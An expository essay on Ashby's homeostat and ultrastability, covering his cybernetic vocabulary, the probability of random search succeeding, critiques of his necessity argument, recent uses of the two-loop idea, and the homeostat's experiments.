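# Ashby's homeostat and ultrastability: what equilibrium between two adaptive systems guarantees to each

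## Adaptation described as stability: Ashby's problem and vocabulary

In March 1948, the British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) completed the homeostat, a machine with four linked units that rewire themselves at random until all of them settle. Ashby called the principle behind it ultrastability, and he proposed it to explain how a brain, if it is a machine, can learn to behave in ways that keep an animal alive. Since the units act on one another and have to settle together, the homeostat is also a small model of several adaptive systems sharing a world.

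Ashby took a degree in zoology at Cambridge and trained in medicine in London. He worked as a psychiatrist from 1930 and later as a hospital pathologist. According to his *Autobiography* (1972), he directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, from 1947 to 1959, and was a professor at the University of Illinois from 1961 to 1970. The theory began as a private hobby. In May 1928, while still a medical student, he started a journal unrelated to his daily work, according to the *Biography* by his daughter Jill Ashby. By 1972 it ran to more than 7,000 pages in 25 volumes, according to Pledge (2016), a curator at the British Library. In June 1959 he wrote in it that he had finally solved the problem he set himself on 7 May 1928, that of finding "whence came the patterning properties of the nervous system".

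Ashby set out the theory in two books. *Design for a Brain* (1952, revised 1960) gives the full argument, once in plain words and once in mathematics. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a textbook for biologists and social scientists who know only elementary algebra. He took his definition of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Ashby stressed that cybernetics deals with how things behave, whatever they are made of, which is why he felt free to use the same few terms for a steam engine, a cat and an economy.

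### The kitten and the fire

Physiologists of Ashby's day kept finding that the brain works like a machine, dependent on its chemistry and on intact pathways, while psychologists found that animals act purposefully and improve with practice. Some writers had declared these findings incompatible, but Ashby thought both were true. He chose a kitten as his test case because he wanted an example so familiar that no flaw in laboratory technique could undermine it.

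A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. As an adult, the same animal sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low, and jumps away when a hot coal falls out. Ashby wanted to know what had changed in its nervous system. He also asked a harder question, which was why the change should tend to be for the better.

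Ashby assumed that living matter has no special vital tendency and that no outside agent steps in to put the parts right. He also refused to explain an action by its later benefit to the animal, which would be circular. He assumed strict determinism, meaning that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He knew this was false for single atoms but thought nerve cells were large enough for it not to matter. He left out consciousness without denying it, because he never found he needed it and because nobody can demonstrate an experience to someone else.

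Ashby argued that the kitten could not inherit the right wiring. He put the number of human genes at about 50,000 and the number of neurons at about 10,000,000,000, far too many for the genes to specify each connection. (Present estimates, with fewer genes and more neurons, make the gap wider.) A trainer can also teach a dog to salivate at the sound of a bell and later teach it not to, although the dog's genes stay the same.

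A worse difficulty is that no part of a nervous system is right or wrong by itself. Ashby's example is an engine driver who sees a red light and bends an elbow to close the throttle. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle, so the correct response to red becomes the wrong one, though no muscle or nerve has changed. An engineer therefore could not build a brain by listing the correct properties of each part and then assembling the parts. They have to come to fit one another without a designer.

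### The terms, with a thermostat

One of Ashby's regular examples was a gas thermostat, in which a capsule swells as it warms and moves a lever that turns down the flame. A thermostat like this, heating a tank of tropical fish, can illustrate all the terms he needed.

A *variable* is a measurable quantity with a definite value at every instant. Ashby's test was whether a pointer on a dial could represent it. The temperature of the water and the flow of gas are both variables. A *system*, in his usage, is a list of variables that an observer has picked, not the apparatus itself. The apparatus has many other properties, such as the age of the glass, that nobody needs to track. The *state* of the system is the set of values its variables have at one moment.

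If the list contains only the water temperature, an observer who reads 24° cannot tell what will happen next, because the tank may be warming or cooling. Adding the gas flow may be enough to make the future predictable. A system is *state-determined* when the present values of its variables fix what they do next, regardless of how they reached those values. Ashby called such a system "absolute" in 1952, but the revised edition has a chapter with the more helpful title *The State-determined System* (1960).

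A *parameter*, such as the setting on the thermostat's dial, is a quantity outside the list that stays constant while the system runs and determines how it behaves. The system's *field* is the whole pattern of paths we would get if we started the tank from every possible combination of temperature and gas flow and drew the path that followed from each on a chart. If the system is state-determined, only one path leaves each point on the chart.

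Pouring a jug of cold water into the tank moves the system to a different point in the same field. Turning the dial from 25° to 28° replaces the field, so water at 26°, which would have cooled before, now warms. Ashby thought it was hardly possible to overstate the importance of distinguishing a change of state from a change of field. On his account, learning is like turning the dial. When the kitten becomes a cat that handles fires well, some parameter of its behaviour has taken a new value.

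A system has *feedback* when one variable affects another and the second affects the first, directly or through other variables. In the tank, temperature acts on the capsule, the capsule on the lever, the lever on the gas, the gas on the flame, and the flame on the temperature. Ashby had a procedure for finding such links without knowing the machinery. The experimenter holds every other variable constant, starts one variable of a pair at different values, and sees whether the other behaves differently, then swaps the two and repeats. The experimenter may well find that one variable affects the other but not the reverse.

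An *equilibrium* (Ashby's usual phrase in 1952 was "resting state") is a state that the system does not leave if nothing disturbs it. Processes can continue in equilibrium, as when a flame keeps a tank at a steady 25°. *Stability* is always relative to a region the observer has chosen. A path is stable if it never leaves the region, and a field is stable there if all its paths are.

A one-variable version of the tank has very short mathematics. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is above the dial setting, and suppose that the flame responds at once. Then

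dx/dt = −kx,

where the parameter k is positive if the lever turns the gas down as the water warms. Any deviation then dies away in proportion to e^(−kt). Fit the lever backwards and k becomes negative, so that the smallest deviation grows. Ashby remarked that nobody can then put a limit on the temperature without bringing in new topics, such as the melting point of the solder.

Many thermostats never come to rest but keep oscillating slightly around the setting. Ashby counted this as stable too, since the temperature stays within limits. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), would replace Ashby's word "equilibrium" with the modern "attractor", which covers cycles as well as points. Shalizi also objects to Ashby's later claim that all isolated state-determined systems go towards equilibrium. Some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them,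 so whether a given system settles has to be established case by case.

### Adaptation as stability

Unlike a thermostat, an animal must keep certain quantities within limits to survive. Ashby called these quantities *essential variables*. Blood pressure is one, since a man whose systolic pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon die. Hair length is not, since cutting it from four inches to one is a trivial change. An observer can identify the essential variables by displacing one quantity after another and noting which displacements the animal recovers from. The line between essential and other variables is not sharp, and Ashby was content with a rough order of importance.

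He then proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. His model was homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's name for the body's automatic regulation of its own condition. For example, if blood sugar falls below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues starve, and if it rises above about 0.18 per cent, other harm occurs. When the level falls to around 0.07, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When the level climbs too high, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Ashby saw much of civilised life the same way, with roofs keeping the skin dry and car brakes protecting the bones from sudden stress.

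Ashby therefore concluded that adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system, provided that the region of stability is the one where all the essential variables lie within their limits. An aquarium thermostat set to 40° can be as stable as one set to 25°, but it will kill the fish. An observer who sees only that the temperature has settled cannot tell whether the fish will survive.

On this definition the grown cat is adapted to the fire and the kitten is not, because the cat's movements keep its skin temperature within limits. The cat's behaviour was easier to explain, since engineers already knew how to build devices that hold a temperature. The kitten has to acquire a working mechanism, so Ashby asked what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it was stable for temperature. His answer was ultrastability, in which a second feedback loop changes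 the system's parameters when its behaviour goes out of bounds.

Ashby treated survival as the measure of good behaviour, but he questioned this himself by asking whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two. He did not fully answer the objection. He limited the claim to simpler creatures and some human activities, and set aside behaviour that serves the species rather than the individual. He also wrote that an animal's stabilising mechanism "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival", since an infection may still be too virulent or a famine too severe.

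### Animal and environment as one system

The stability in this definition belongs to the animal and its environment together. Sweating cools a body only if the surrounding air can take up more moisture, and the cat needs the fire to keep warm. Ashby defined the environment by its function, as the variables that affect the organism together with those the organism affects. He then treated organism and environment as a single state-determined system with feedback running through both. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convenience. A sculptor's chisel can count as part of the sculptor or as part of the material the sculptor is trying to control. Ashby warned readers not to credit the nervous system with a property of "the system", because that property belongs to the whole.

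Stability is a property of a whole system. A gas thermostat has a loop of six links, from the effect of heat on the capsule round to the effect of the flame on the heat. Even when five are fixed, the sixth can determine whether the temperature stays steady or runs away. Ashby therefore pointed out that we can't infer from the stability of two separate systems whether they will be stable together.

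It is easy to construct a case. Take two rooms, each with a thermostat that brings it back to normal after any disturbance. Connect them so that each thermostat's setting rises by two degrees for every degree by which the other room is too warm. If x and y are the two deviations from normal, then

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x.

When both rooms are one degree too warm, each setting is two degrees too high, so both rooms heat up, which raises both settings again. The temperatures keep rising, though neither thermostat is faulty. If one of the connections is reversed, so that warmth in the second room lowers the setting in the first, the same two thermostats bring both rooms back to normal.

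Joining two animals raises a further problem, because both have essential variables. A fire has none, so when the kitten and the fire reach equilibrium, only the kitten has anything at stake. In some of Ashby's other examples both parties have something at stake, though he did not pursue this. One is a bird chasing a butterfly, where each steers by the other's movements and is part of the other's environment. He used it to show that the bird, the butterfly and the air make up one state-determined system.

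*An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses a cat and a mouse to describe survival as stability. Let M₁ to Mₖ be the states in which the mouse is alive, and let C be the operation of the cat. The mouse survives if C takes its present state to a state in the same set. If the mouse always survives, C(M₁) to C(Mₖ) all lie within the set, which is what it means for the set to be stable. The definition treats the cat only as an operation and gives it no set of living states, although a cat that never catches anything will eventually starve.

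When both the bird and the butterfly have limits to keep within, "all the essential variables" could mean the bird's, the butterfly's, or both. Their chase can reach an equilibrium that keeps only the bird within its limits. If two adaptive systems act on each other until neither changes any more, what does that equilibrium guarantee to each?

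## Ultrastability: changing the rules until behaviour stays within limits

Ashby had ruled out any outside agent, so if learning is like turning a dial, both the dial and whatever turns it must belong to the whole system of animal and environment. He needed a part that stays constant long enough to act as a parameter, then jumps to a new value and stays constant again. He called this a "step-function" in 1952 and a "step-mechanism" in the revised edition.

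One of his examples is a weight hanging from a strand of elastic. While the strand holds, the weight bobs up and down, and the stiffness of the elastic is a parameter of the weight's motion. If the weight stretches the strand too far, the strand breaks, its stiffness drops to zero and the weight falls. The length at which the strand breaks is a *critical state*, meaning a value that triggers a step-mechanism.

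An observer who records only the weight's position and speed will see one field suddenly replace another for no visible reason, but recording the stiffness as well reveals a single state-determined system whose field never changes. Ashby thought this could settle an old quarrel over whether living organisms are strictly determinate or can change spontaneously. Both sides are right, the determinists about the complete list of variables and their opponents about the *main variables*, the quantities that change continuously as the system behaves.

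### Rejecting fields until one holds

When a step-mechanism jumps, the main variables get a new field, which determines whether they will reach a critical state and set off another jump. An *ultrastable system* is a state-determined system with enough step-mechanisms for this cycle to continue as long as necessary. The cycle ends at the first field that does not lead to a critical state. Ashby called this field *terminal*. In his formal statement, an ultrastable system "acts selectively towards the fields of the main variables", keeping only those that do not lead to a critical state.

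The supply of fields is rarely a problem. If each step-mechanism has two values, n of them provide up to 2ⁿ fields. Ashby worked out that a man who used ten fields a second, day and night for seventy years, without repeating one, would need only thirty-five step-mechanisms.

Ashby's main example has two main variables, so we can draw the state of the system as a point on a chart. Critical states surround a region in the middle. The point starts inside this region and follows a path under field I to the boundary, where a step-mechanism jumps. The jump leaves the point where it is but replaces the paths around it with those of field II, and its new path leads to another critical state. The next jump produces field III, which has a stable equilibrium inside the region, but the path from the point's current position leads further out, and a step-mechanism jumps again. Under field IV, the path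 runs inwards to an equilibrium, where the point stops. Nothing triggers another jump, so field IV is terminal.

The system loses field III even though other starting points would have led to the field's equilibrium, because only the path the system is actually on matters.

The fish tank, with its equation dx/dt = −kx, is a one-variable example. Suppose the fish die if the water is 5° off, and a switch draws a new k at random between −1 and 1 whenever the water is 3° or more off, with a short pause between draws. The tank starts one degree too warm with its lever backwards, at k = −0.5, so it heats up until it is 3° off. The switch draws −0.2, and the water keeps warming, but more slowly. The switch then draws 0.7, the water returns to the setting, and the draws stop. The switch works without any information about which way round the lever is.

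### A fast loop and a slow loop

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces Ashby's 1960 definition, which describes the same arrangement as two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the environment and a "reacting part" act on each other continuously, through the senses and the muscles. The slow loop, which works intermittently, runs from the environment to certain variables, and from them to step-mechanisms that set the reacting part's parameters. The step-mechanisms jump only when those variables leave given limits.

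In the kitten, the fast loop runs from the heat on its skin to its movements, which change its distance from the fire and therefore the heat it feels. The slow loop acts when the kitten burns itself, and it changes which movement follows which sensation. An animal can go round the fast loop thousands of times without setting off the slow one. The slow loop registers only that a limit has been passed, not which parameter was at fault or which way to change it.

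In the university lecture *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) points out that step-mechanisms are only one way to build the slow loop. Di Paolo had simulated an alternative, a light-seeking robot whose artificial neurons become easier to modify when their activity is too high or too low. Swapping the robot's left and right sensors made it unstable. Its connections then began to change, and it eventually approached the light again.

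### Autopilots, thermostats and gradients

Ashby used an automatic pilot to show how ultrastability differs from ordinary stability. The pilot keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the pilot will increase every roll and never correct the error. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll brought it to a critical state, its step-mechanisms would start to jump to new settings. At the first suitable setting, it would level the plane, and from then on it would work like an ordinary autopilot.

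Ashby wrote that one could safely connect such a pilot at random. That is true only if the plane reaches the critical roll early enough to survive the bad settings.

Ashby also argued that ultrastability reduces how much a designer has to specify. A linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable. An ultrastable system needs about six general rules, such as that step-mechanisms exist and that their critical states lie inside the limits of the essential variables. The same rules apply to every part, however many parts there are. This was his answer to the shortage of genes, since there might well be enough to specify six rules. He added that natural selection could have built the arrangement gradually, since even one well-placed step-mechanism might help an animal survive.

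An ultrastable system arrives at homeostasis. Insulin and adrenaline hold blood sugar steady through connections the body already has, whereas ultrastability is a way of finding connections that work. Once the system has found them, the slow loop stops changing them and an ordinary homeostatic mechanism remains.

Ultrastability differs more sharply from most present machine learning. A neural network that learns by gradient descent repeatedly computes which small change to each parameter would reduce its error, then makes those changes. In the ultrastable systems that Ashby analysed mathematically, each new setting is a random draw unrelated to the last one, and the search ends at the first setting that works, even if much better ones exist. Each trial also either fails or succeeds completely. Ashby noted that one of his records shows three completely useless trials followed by a completely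 successful one, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day.

An ultrastable system's only memory is its current setting. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to search again as though the first were new. But if the two environments keep alternating, only a setting that suits both can last. If one setting in ten suits each environment, and the chances are independent, one in a hundred suits both.

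### How many trials it takes

Let p be the chance that a new field is stable, and suppose that this chance is the same at every trial and independent of earlier trials. Write q for 1 − p. The first success comes at trial u if u − 1 failures precede it, which has probability pqᵘ⁻¹. The average number of trials, counting the successful one, is therefore

p + 2pq + 3pq² + 4pq³ + … = p/(1 − q)² = 1/p.

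We can also find the average, N, more quickly. The system always makes one trial, and with probability q it is then back where it started, so N = 1 + qN, which again gives N = 1/p.

In the fish tank, half of all settings are stable, so a tank wired at random needs two trials on average to find a stable one. If one setting in ten is stable, the average is ten trials, but about 35 per cent of searches take more than ten and 12 per cent take more than twenty. Since nothing carries over from one trial to the next, a system that has already failed fifty times needs another ten trials on average.

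The value of p depends on the environment as much as on the animal. In a large system, p can be so small that the search never ends in practice. If the environment contains a second ultrastable system, p may change every time that system changes a parameter, and then the formula no longer applies as it stands.

### Terminal fields that are not stable

A field is terminal if the system's path meets no critical state. Ashby admitted that this is weaker than being stable. He described a field with an equilibrium that only one path reaches. A system that happened to be on that path would keep the field, although almost any push would send it somewhere else. In other terminal fields, the system circles endlessly or comes to rest right beside a critical state.

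He had two reasons for thinking such fields would be uncommon. One is that they are harder to enter. A field that is stable from only a tenth of the system's possible starting points is only a tenth as likely to become terminal as a wholly stable field. Suppose that half of all new fields are stable from 10 per cent of starting points, and the other half from 90 per cent. Only a tenth of the fields that the system keeps will be of the first kind.

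The other reason is that small random disturbances keep acting on the system. If an equilibrium lies close to a critical state, a disturbance may push the system across that state, and the system then has to find another field. Let k be the chance that a terminal field survives one such disturbance, and let φ(k) describe how often the search produces fields with each value of k. After many disturbances, the share of time that the system spends in fields with a given k is proportional to φ(k)/(1 − k). If the search produces two types of field equally often, and the first survives half of all disturbances while the second survives 99 in 100, the system will eventually spend about 98 per cent of its time in the second type.

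This reply is sound, but it concerns averages, so a particular system may still be in a bad field at any given moment. A bad field can also last indefinitely if no disturbance happens to push the system into a critical state. And the system discards each bad field only by reaching a critical state again, which could be dangerous for an animal if its critical states are close to its survival limits.

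### Must organisms be ultrastable?

Ashby claimed that ultrastability is "not merely plausible but necessary" in living things. His argument runs as follows.

1. An organism and its environment form a state-determined system.
2. The organism sometimes changes from one regular way of behaving to another.
3. A change of this sort requires a step-mechanism.
4. The organism has many step-mechanisms.
5. It adapts by trial and error. It makes trials only when something irritates it, gives each a finite time, continues while the irritation lasts, and stops at the first trial that brings relief. Each trial is merely different from the last, and no better.

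The first four premises make the organism ultrastable by definition. The fifth requires its critical states to lie between its normal condition and the limits of its essential variables.

Ashby supported the inference from changed behaviour to a step-mechanism by imagining a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart at every test for a whole day, then quickens it at every test the next morning. Some variable must have changed. It must have held one value throughout the first day, or the results would have varied, and a different value throughout the next morning, so it behaved as a step-mechanism.

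However, nobody tested the heart during the night, when the variable could have drifted smoothly from one value to the other. The mathematical version of the argument avoids this gap only because Ashby assumed that the fields "interchange instantaneously". He also held that anything that behaves towards a system as a step-mechanism *is* one, whatever its inner workings. That protects the theorem but leaves it with little content, since "step-mechanism" then only names the abrupt change it was supposed to explain.

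A variable can also drift for a long time with little visible effect and then quickly make a large difference. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to predict the right answer, though no one told the participants. Forty-nine of them switched to the new strategy more abruptly than anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful.

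The researchers gave an equivalent task to 99 very small neural networks that learned by gradient descent at a constant rate. Some of these also switched abruptly after a long delay. Each input passed through a multiplying gate, and a training penalty kept the colour gate nearly shut while the network slowly learned the colour rule behind it. When the gate began to open, the opening and the learning reinforced each other, and behaviour shifted quickly. Nothing in these networks stays constant and then jumps. The switch also didn't need a rise in errors to trigger it, as it would if trials began only under irritation. So an abrupt change of behaviour is not good evidence for a step-mechanism, at least if "step-mechanism" means a part that a critical state triggers.

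Ashby conceded that direct evidence for step-mechanisms in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", though he thought nobody had looked for it systematically. His candidates included nerve endings that grow out and make or break contact with other cells, and closed circuits of neurons that either go quiet or fire at full strength.

### Do animals search at random?

The argument does not establish random search either, because it includes random search in the definition of trial and error. The evidence for random search has to come from watching animals.

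One of Ashby's cases was an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat on an electrified grill that it could switch off by pressing a pedal. The rat jumped, squealed, bit the grill and thrashed about until it hit the pedal. After ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. On Ashby's account, the shocks kept changing the connections in the rat's brain until it had a set that made it respond to pain by pressing the pedal.

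The ten trials are a slight problem for Ashby's account, since a system that keeps its first successful field might be expected to go straight to the pedal on the second trial. His point about odd fields suggests an answer. A field that led to the pedal from one corner of the box may fail from another, so later shocks would eliminate it. But gradual learning would explain the ten trials equally well.

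His other case was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it responds when an experimenter keeps sending irritating particles into its mouth. It bends away, then reverses the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. Later researchers dismissed the report after a failed replication that had used a different species.

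Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species and plastic beads, and saw all the reactions Jennings had reported. Individuals varied a lot, but the reactions had a typical order. In 40 of 44 cases, bending or reversing the hairs came before the first contraction, and all 44 animals that detached had contracted first. This looks like a fixed repertoire that tends to put detachment, the most drastic response, last, rather than random draws.

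Chance seems to play a role at the end of the sequence. After each contraction, the animals detached with a probability of about one half, regardless of how many times they had already contracted. This is the same process as Ashby's search with p = ½, and it gives an average of two contractions before detachment.

Random search can work in some biological networks. In *Exploratory Adaptation in Large Random Networks*, Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2016) simulated a cell whose gene network starts trying random configurations when it violates a constraint, and stops if it reaches a stable state that satisfies it. The search succeeded when the network had hubs, genes that act on many others. This makes Ashby's mechanism plausible for cells, though it does not show that they have to use it.

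Only a fairly modest part of the necessity argument survives. If an animal's way of behaving has changed, some parameter has changed. If harm drives the changes and relief stops them, the animal will tend to keep whatever brought relief. This holds whether the changes are random, ordered or gradual.

### The two speeds in recent work

Researchers still use Ashby's two loops, often without the random search. In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Šekrst (2026) uses ultrastability to argue that a fungus, which has no nerves, can meet a basic standard for cognition by reorganising itself when ordinary regulation fails. Šekrst also requires some ability to anticipate, which Ashby's mechanism lacks because its slow loop acts only after the system reaches a critical state.

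Li (2026), in *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments*, uses the idea to design a computer memory. The design builds on the Hopfield network, which stores a fixed set of patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged piece. A fast process matches noisy input to a stored memory and follows that memory if it drifts. A slow process creates new memories or merges duplicates, but it runs only when the mismatch is large and persistent, so ordinary noise does not cause constant restructuring.

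Li also freezes established memories so that learning something new does not erase them, which repairs the weakness Ashby had noticed. In tests on synthetic data, the memory store grew to about the size an exhaustive search would have chosen. Its recall of individual items was no better than that of strong existing methods.

A more consequential change is to let the limits themselves move. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply ultrastability to AI agents that work through long tasks. Their fast loop keeps an agent close to its current goal. If the agent keeps straying, their slow loop changes the region that counts as acceptable, for instance by reformulating the goal or asking a human. They attribute this arrangement to Ashby, but in his version the limits stay fixed and the slow loop changes the wiring. Ashby explained that moving the critical states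 would give an ultrastable system a different goal, but he treated this as separate from the search.

Nguy (2026), in *Allostatic Control Systems*, distinguishes the two ideas and asks when a controller should revise its own target. Nguy simulated a controller that revised its target only after gathering enough evidence about past results. It performed 1.51 per cent worse than one that adapted in the same way without waiting, largely because the environment had often changed again before the correction took effect.

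An equilibrium guarantees much less if the slow loop can move the limits. When the limits are fixed, a settled system is at least inside them, but when they can move, it may have settled only because they widened. For example, a tank could respond to overheating by raising its upper temperature limit.

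## The homeostat and its experiments

Each unit of Ashby's homeostat began to change its connections when its magnet swung about 45° from the centre. Nothing in the machine could alter this limit, so the homeostat could adapt only by changing its connections.

Pledge traces the idea to 1936, when Ashby was a pathologist at St Andrew's Mental Hospital. Twelve years later, after some trouble with short circuits and burnt-out parts, he had a working machine made from four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Until then the case for ultrastability had rested on logic alone, and Ashby wanted an independent test of it.

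### One unit

A magnet pivots on top of each unit, and its angle from the centre is the unit's main variable. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes keep one end of the trough at a higher voltage than the other, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points.

The wire leads to a valve (a vacuum tube), and the voltage on the wire controls how much current the valve passes. Another part of the circuit carries a constant current. When the magnet is central, the valve passes the same amount and the unit has no output. When the magnet is off-centre, the valve passes more or less than this, and the difference flows out of the unit as its output. The output is therefore roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation, and its direction depends on which side the magnet is on.

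Four coils act on each unit's magnet. Three carry currents from the other units, and the fourth carries the unit's own output back to it. Each current first passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets what fraction of it gets through. The four units have sixteen such connections, so an operator has thirty-two settings to choose. Some combinations make the magnets move to the centre and resist being moved from it, while others make them swing away from it faster and faster.

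Under hand control, the homeostat is an ordinary machine, stable or unstable depending on its settings. The uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, makes it ultrastable. The operator can route a unit's inputs through this switch instead of through the hand controls. Each position has its own components, which set the direction and strength of the inputs. Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had chosen them to make the machine stable.

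When the magnet swings to about 45°, the unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the uniselector starts to step. It steps once every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back and the relay opens, then stays in its last position.

Ashby needed a separate device to produce the pause between steps. If the uniselector moved too soon, it would discard a good setting before the magnet had time to swing back, but if it waited too long, a bad setting could do serious damage. He thought animals must face the same difficulty, and must sometimes fail because they give up a good method too early or stick with a useless one.

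### Four units joined

The machine's four uniselectors have 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings. At one combination every two and a half seconds, trying them all would take more than eleven days.

Ashby derived the machine's equations from the forces on a magnet. If xᵢ is the angle of magnet i, then

m d²xᵢ/dt² = −k dxᵢ/dt + c(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄).

Here m depends on the magnet's inertia, k on the drag of the water, and c on the valve and the voltage across the trough. Each a is a weight. For example, a₁₂ is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and it is negative if a deviation in unit 2 pushes magnet 1 the other way. When the drag is strong enough to make inertia negligible, the left-hand side drops out. With a suitable unit of time, this leaves

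dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄.

Each magnet's rate of change is thus a weighted sum of all four positions.

Each unit's uniselector sets only the weights in that unit's own equation, which apply to the currents entering it. A unit can therefore change how it responds to its neighbours, but not how they respond to it.

The equations also make the homeostat an unusually easy case of several systems settling together. When all four angles are zero, all four rates of change are zero whatever the weights, so the centre is always an equilibrium. Except for special combinations of weights, it is the only one. The uniselectors only have to make it stable. All four magnets can be central at once, whereas two animals may need things that they cannot both have.

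### Reversed connections

The simplest experiment used one unit, which Ashby connected to itself through its uniselector. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between output and input, so that any deviation grew. The magnet moved past the critical state, the uniselector stepped once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When Ashby reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

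For the next experiment he joined two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the uniselector. At first the pair was stable, and when he pushed magnet 2 up, magnet 1 went up as well. He then reversed the connection from 1 to 2. Both magnets moved away from their central positions, and unit 1's uniselector found a stable setting at its first step. Now an upward push on magnet 2 sent magnet 1 down. Unit 1 had reversed its response, which compensated for Ashby's reversal. When he reversed the connection once more, the uniselector compensated again after three steps.

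A simplified version of the pair shows why this works. Suppose each unit also has some feedback of its own that draws it towards the centre:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ax₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + bx₁.

The solutions grow or shrink at the rates −1 ± √(ab), so the pair is stable if ab is less than 1. If ab is negative, the root is imaginary, and the magnets swing from side to side as they settle. When a = 2 and b = −2, ab is −4 and the pair is stable. If the operator then reverses b to 2, ab becomes 4, one of the rates becomes +1, and the magnets move steadily away from equilibrium. If the uniselector then changes a to −2, ab is −4 again and the pair is stable.

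But a = 0.3 would also have worked, since ab would then be 0.6. Unit 1 would then hardly respond to unit 2. The uniselector would have kept this setting just as readily, so a reversal by one party need not cause a matching reversal by the other.

Ashby then arranged three units in a ring. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 acted on unit 3 through a hand control, and unit 3 acted on unit 1 through a fixed connection that always pushed magnet 1 in the opposite direction to magnet 3. When he pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed it down in turn, and unit 3 then pushed magnet 1 back up. A ring like this opposes a disturbance only if an odd number of its links reverse the direction of movement, and this ring had one such link.

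Ashby reversed the link from 2 to 3. With two reversing links, the ring amplified every disturbance, and the magnets swung further and further from the center. The uniselector stepped until the ring became stable. When Ashby pushed magnet 1 again, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, so all three links were now reversing.

In each of these three experiments, only one uniselector adapted. The other connections were either fixed or under Ashby's control. The experiments therefore show an adaptive system adjusting to a partner that does not adapt in return, which is a simpler case than two adaptive systems reaching equilibrium with each other.

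The searches took about as many steps as Ashby's theory predicts. If half the settings have the right sign, a search should take two trials on average, as in the fish tank. The single unit's two searches took one and four steps, and the pair's took one and three, an average of 2.25. Four searches are far too few to test the prediction properly.

Ashby compared the pair of units to a rat that has learned to take the right fork of a maze and then finds the food down the left one. He also compared the homeostat's recoveries to what happens when an experimenter crosses an animal's muscles. In work published in 1915, a researcher named Marina surgically swapped two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye. The muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards, yet after the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together.

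Ashby argued that, for the cerebral cortex, the muscles and bones are as much part of the environment as a lever in the monkey's cage, and that a reversal in any of them calls for the same kind of compensation. The homeostat shows that random rewiring can produce such a recovery, but it is not evidence that the monkey's brain recovered this way.

### A glass fibre and an alternating switch

After the machine was finished, Ashby tried complications that nobody had thought of while building it. In one test, three units were stable together until he joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre, which forced them to move as one. This made the system unstable, so the uniselectors stepped until they reached a new terminal field. Ashby then pushed a magnet to check that the system was stable, and it returned to the centre.

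He then gently lifted the fibre away, and the system became unstable again because its new settings were stable only with the fibre in place. Ashby took this as a success, since the machine had adjusted to a peculiar condition and even made use of it. An equilibrium can therefore depend on a constraint that none of the parts controls. While the fibre was on, an observer could not have seen from the magnets at rest that their stability depended on it.

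In another experiment, Ashby alternated the machine between two environments. He put some connections under uniselector control and others under hand control, and occasionally reversed one of the hand-operated commutators. The first uniselector setting was stable with the commutator in only one position, so a reversal made the uniselector step to another setting. That one happened to be stable in both positions, and later reversals no longer made the uniselector step. The magnets still responded to a push slightly differently in the two commutator positions. Ashby compared the machine to a snake, whose way of moving works in both undergrowth and water.

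### A trainer

Ashby also took part in an experiment. He joined three units and decided that when he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 should move the opposite way. Whenever it moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which made the uniselectors step. He had to do this after each of the first two tests. At the third test, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, so he left magnet 3 alone. Magnet 2 responded the same way at the next two tests.

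In Ashby's terms, the trainer was part of the system, and "punishment" meant that the trainer's rule made some of the machine's settings unstable. An obedient assistant or a simple apparatus could have applied the rule just as well. The rule never changed, so again only one side adapted.

### What the tracings leave out

The evidence for all these results comes from tracings in which a pen recorded each magnet's movements and marked each step of a uniselector. Ashby chose which tracings to print and called some of them typical, but he did not say how many runs he had made for each or how many had failed. The tracings show that the machine can recover from these disturbances, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so or how long it usually takes.

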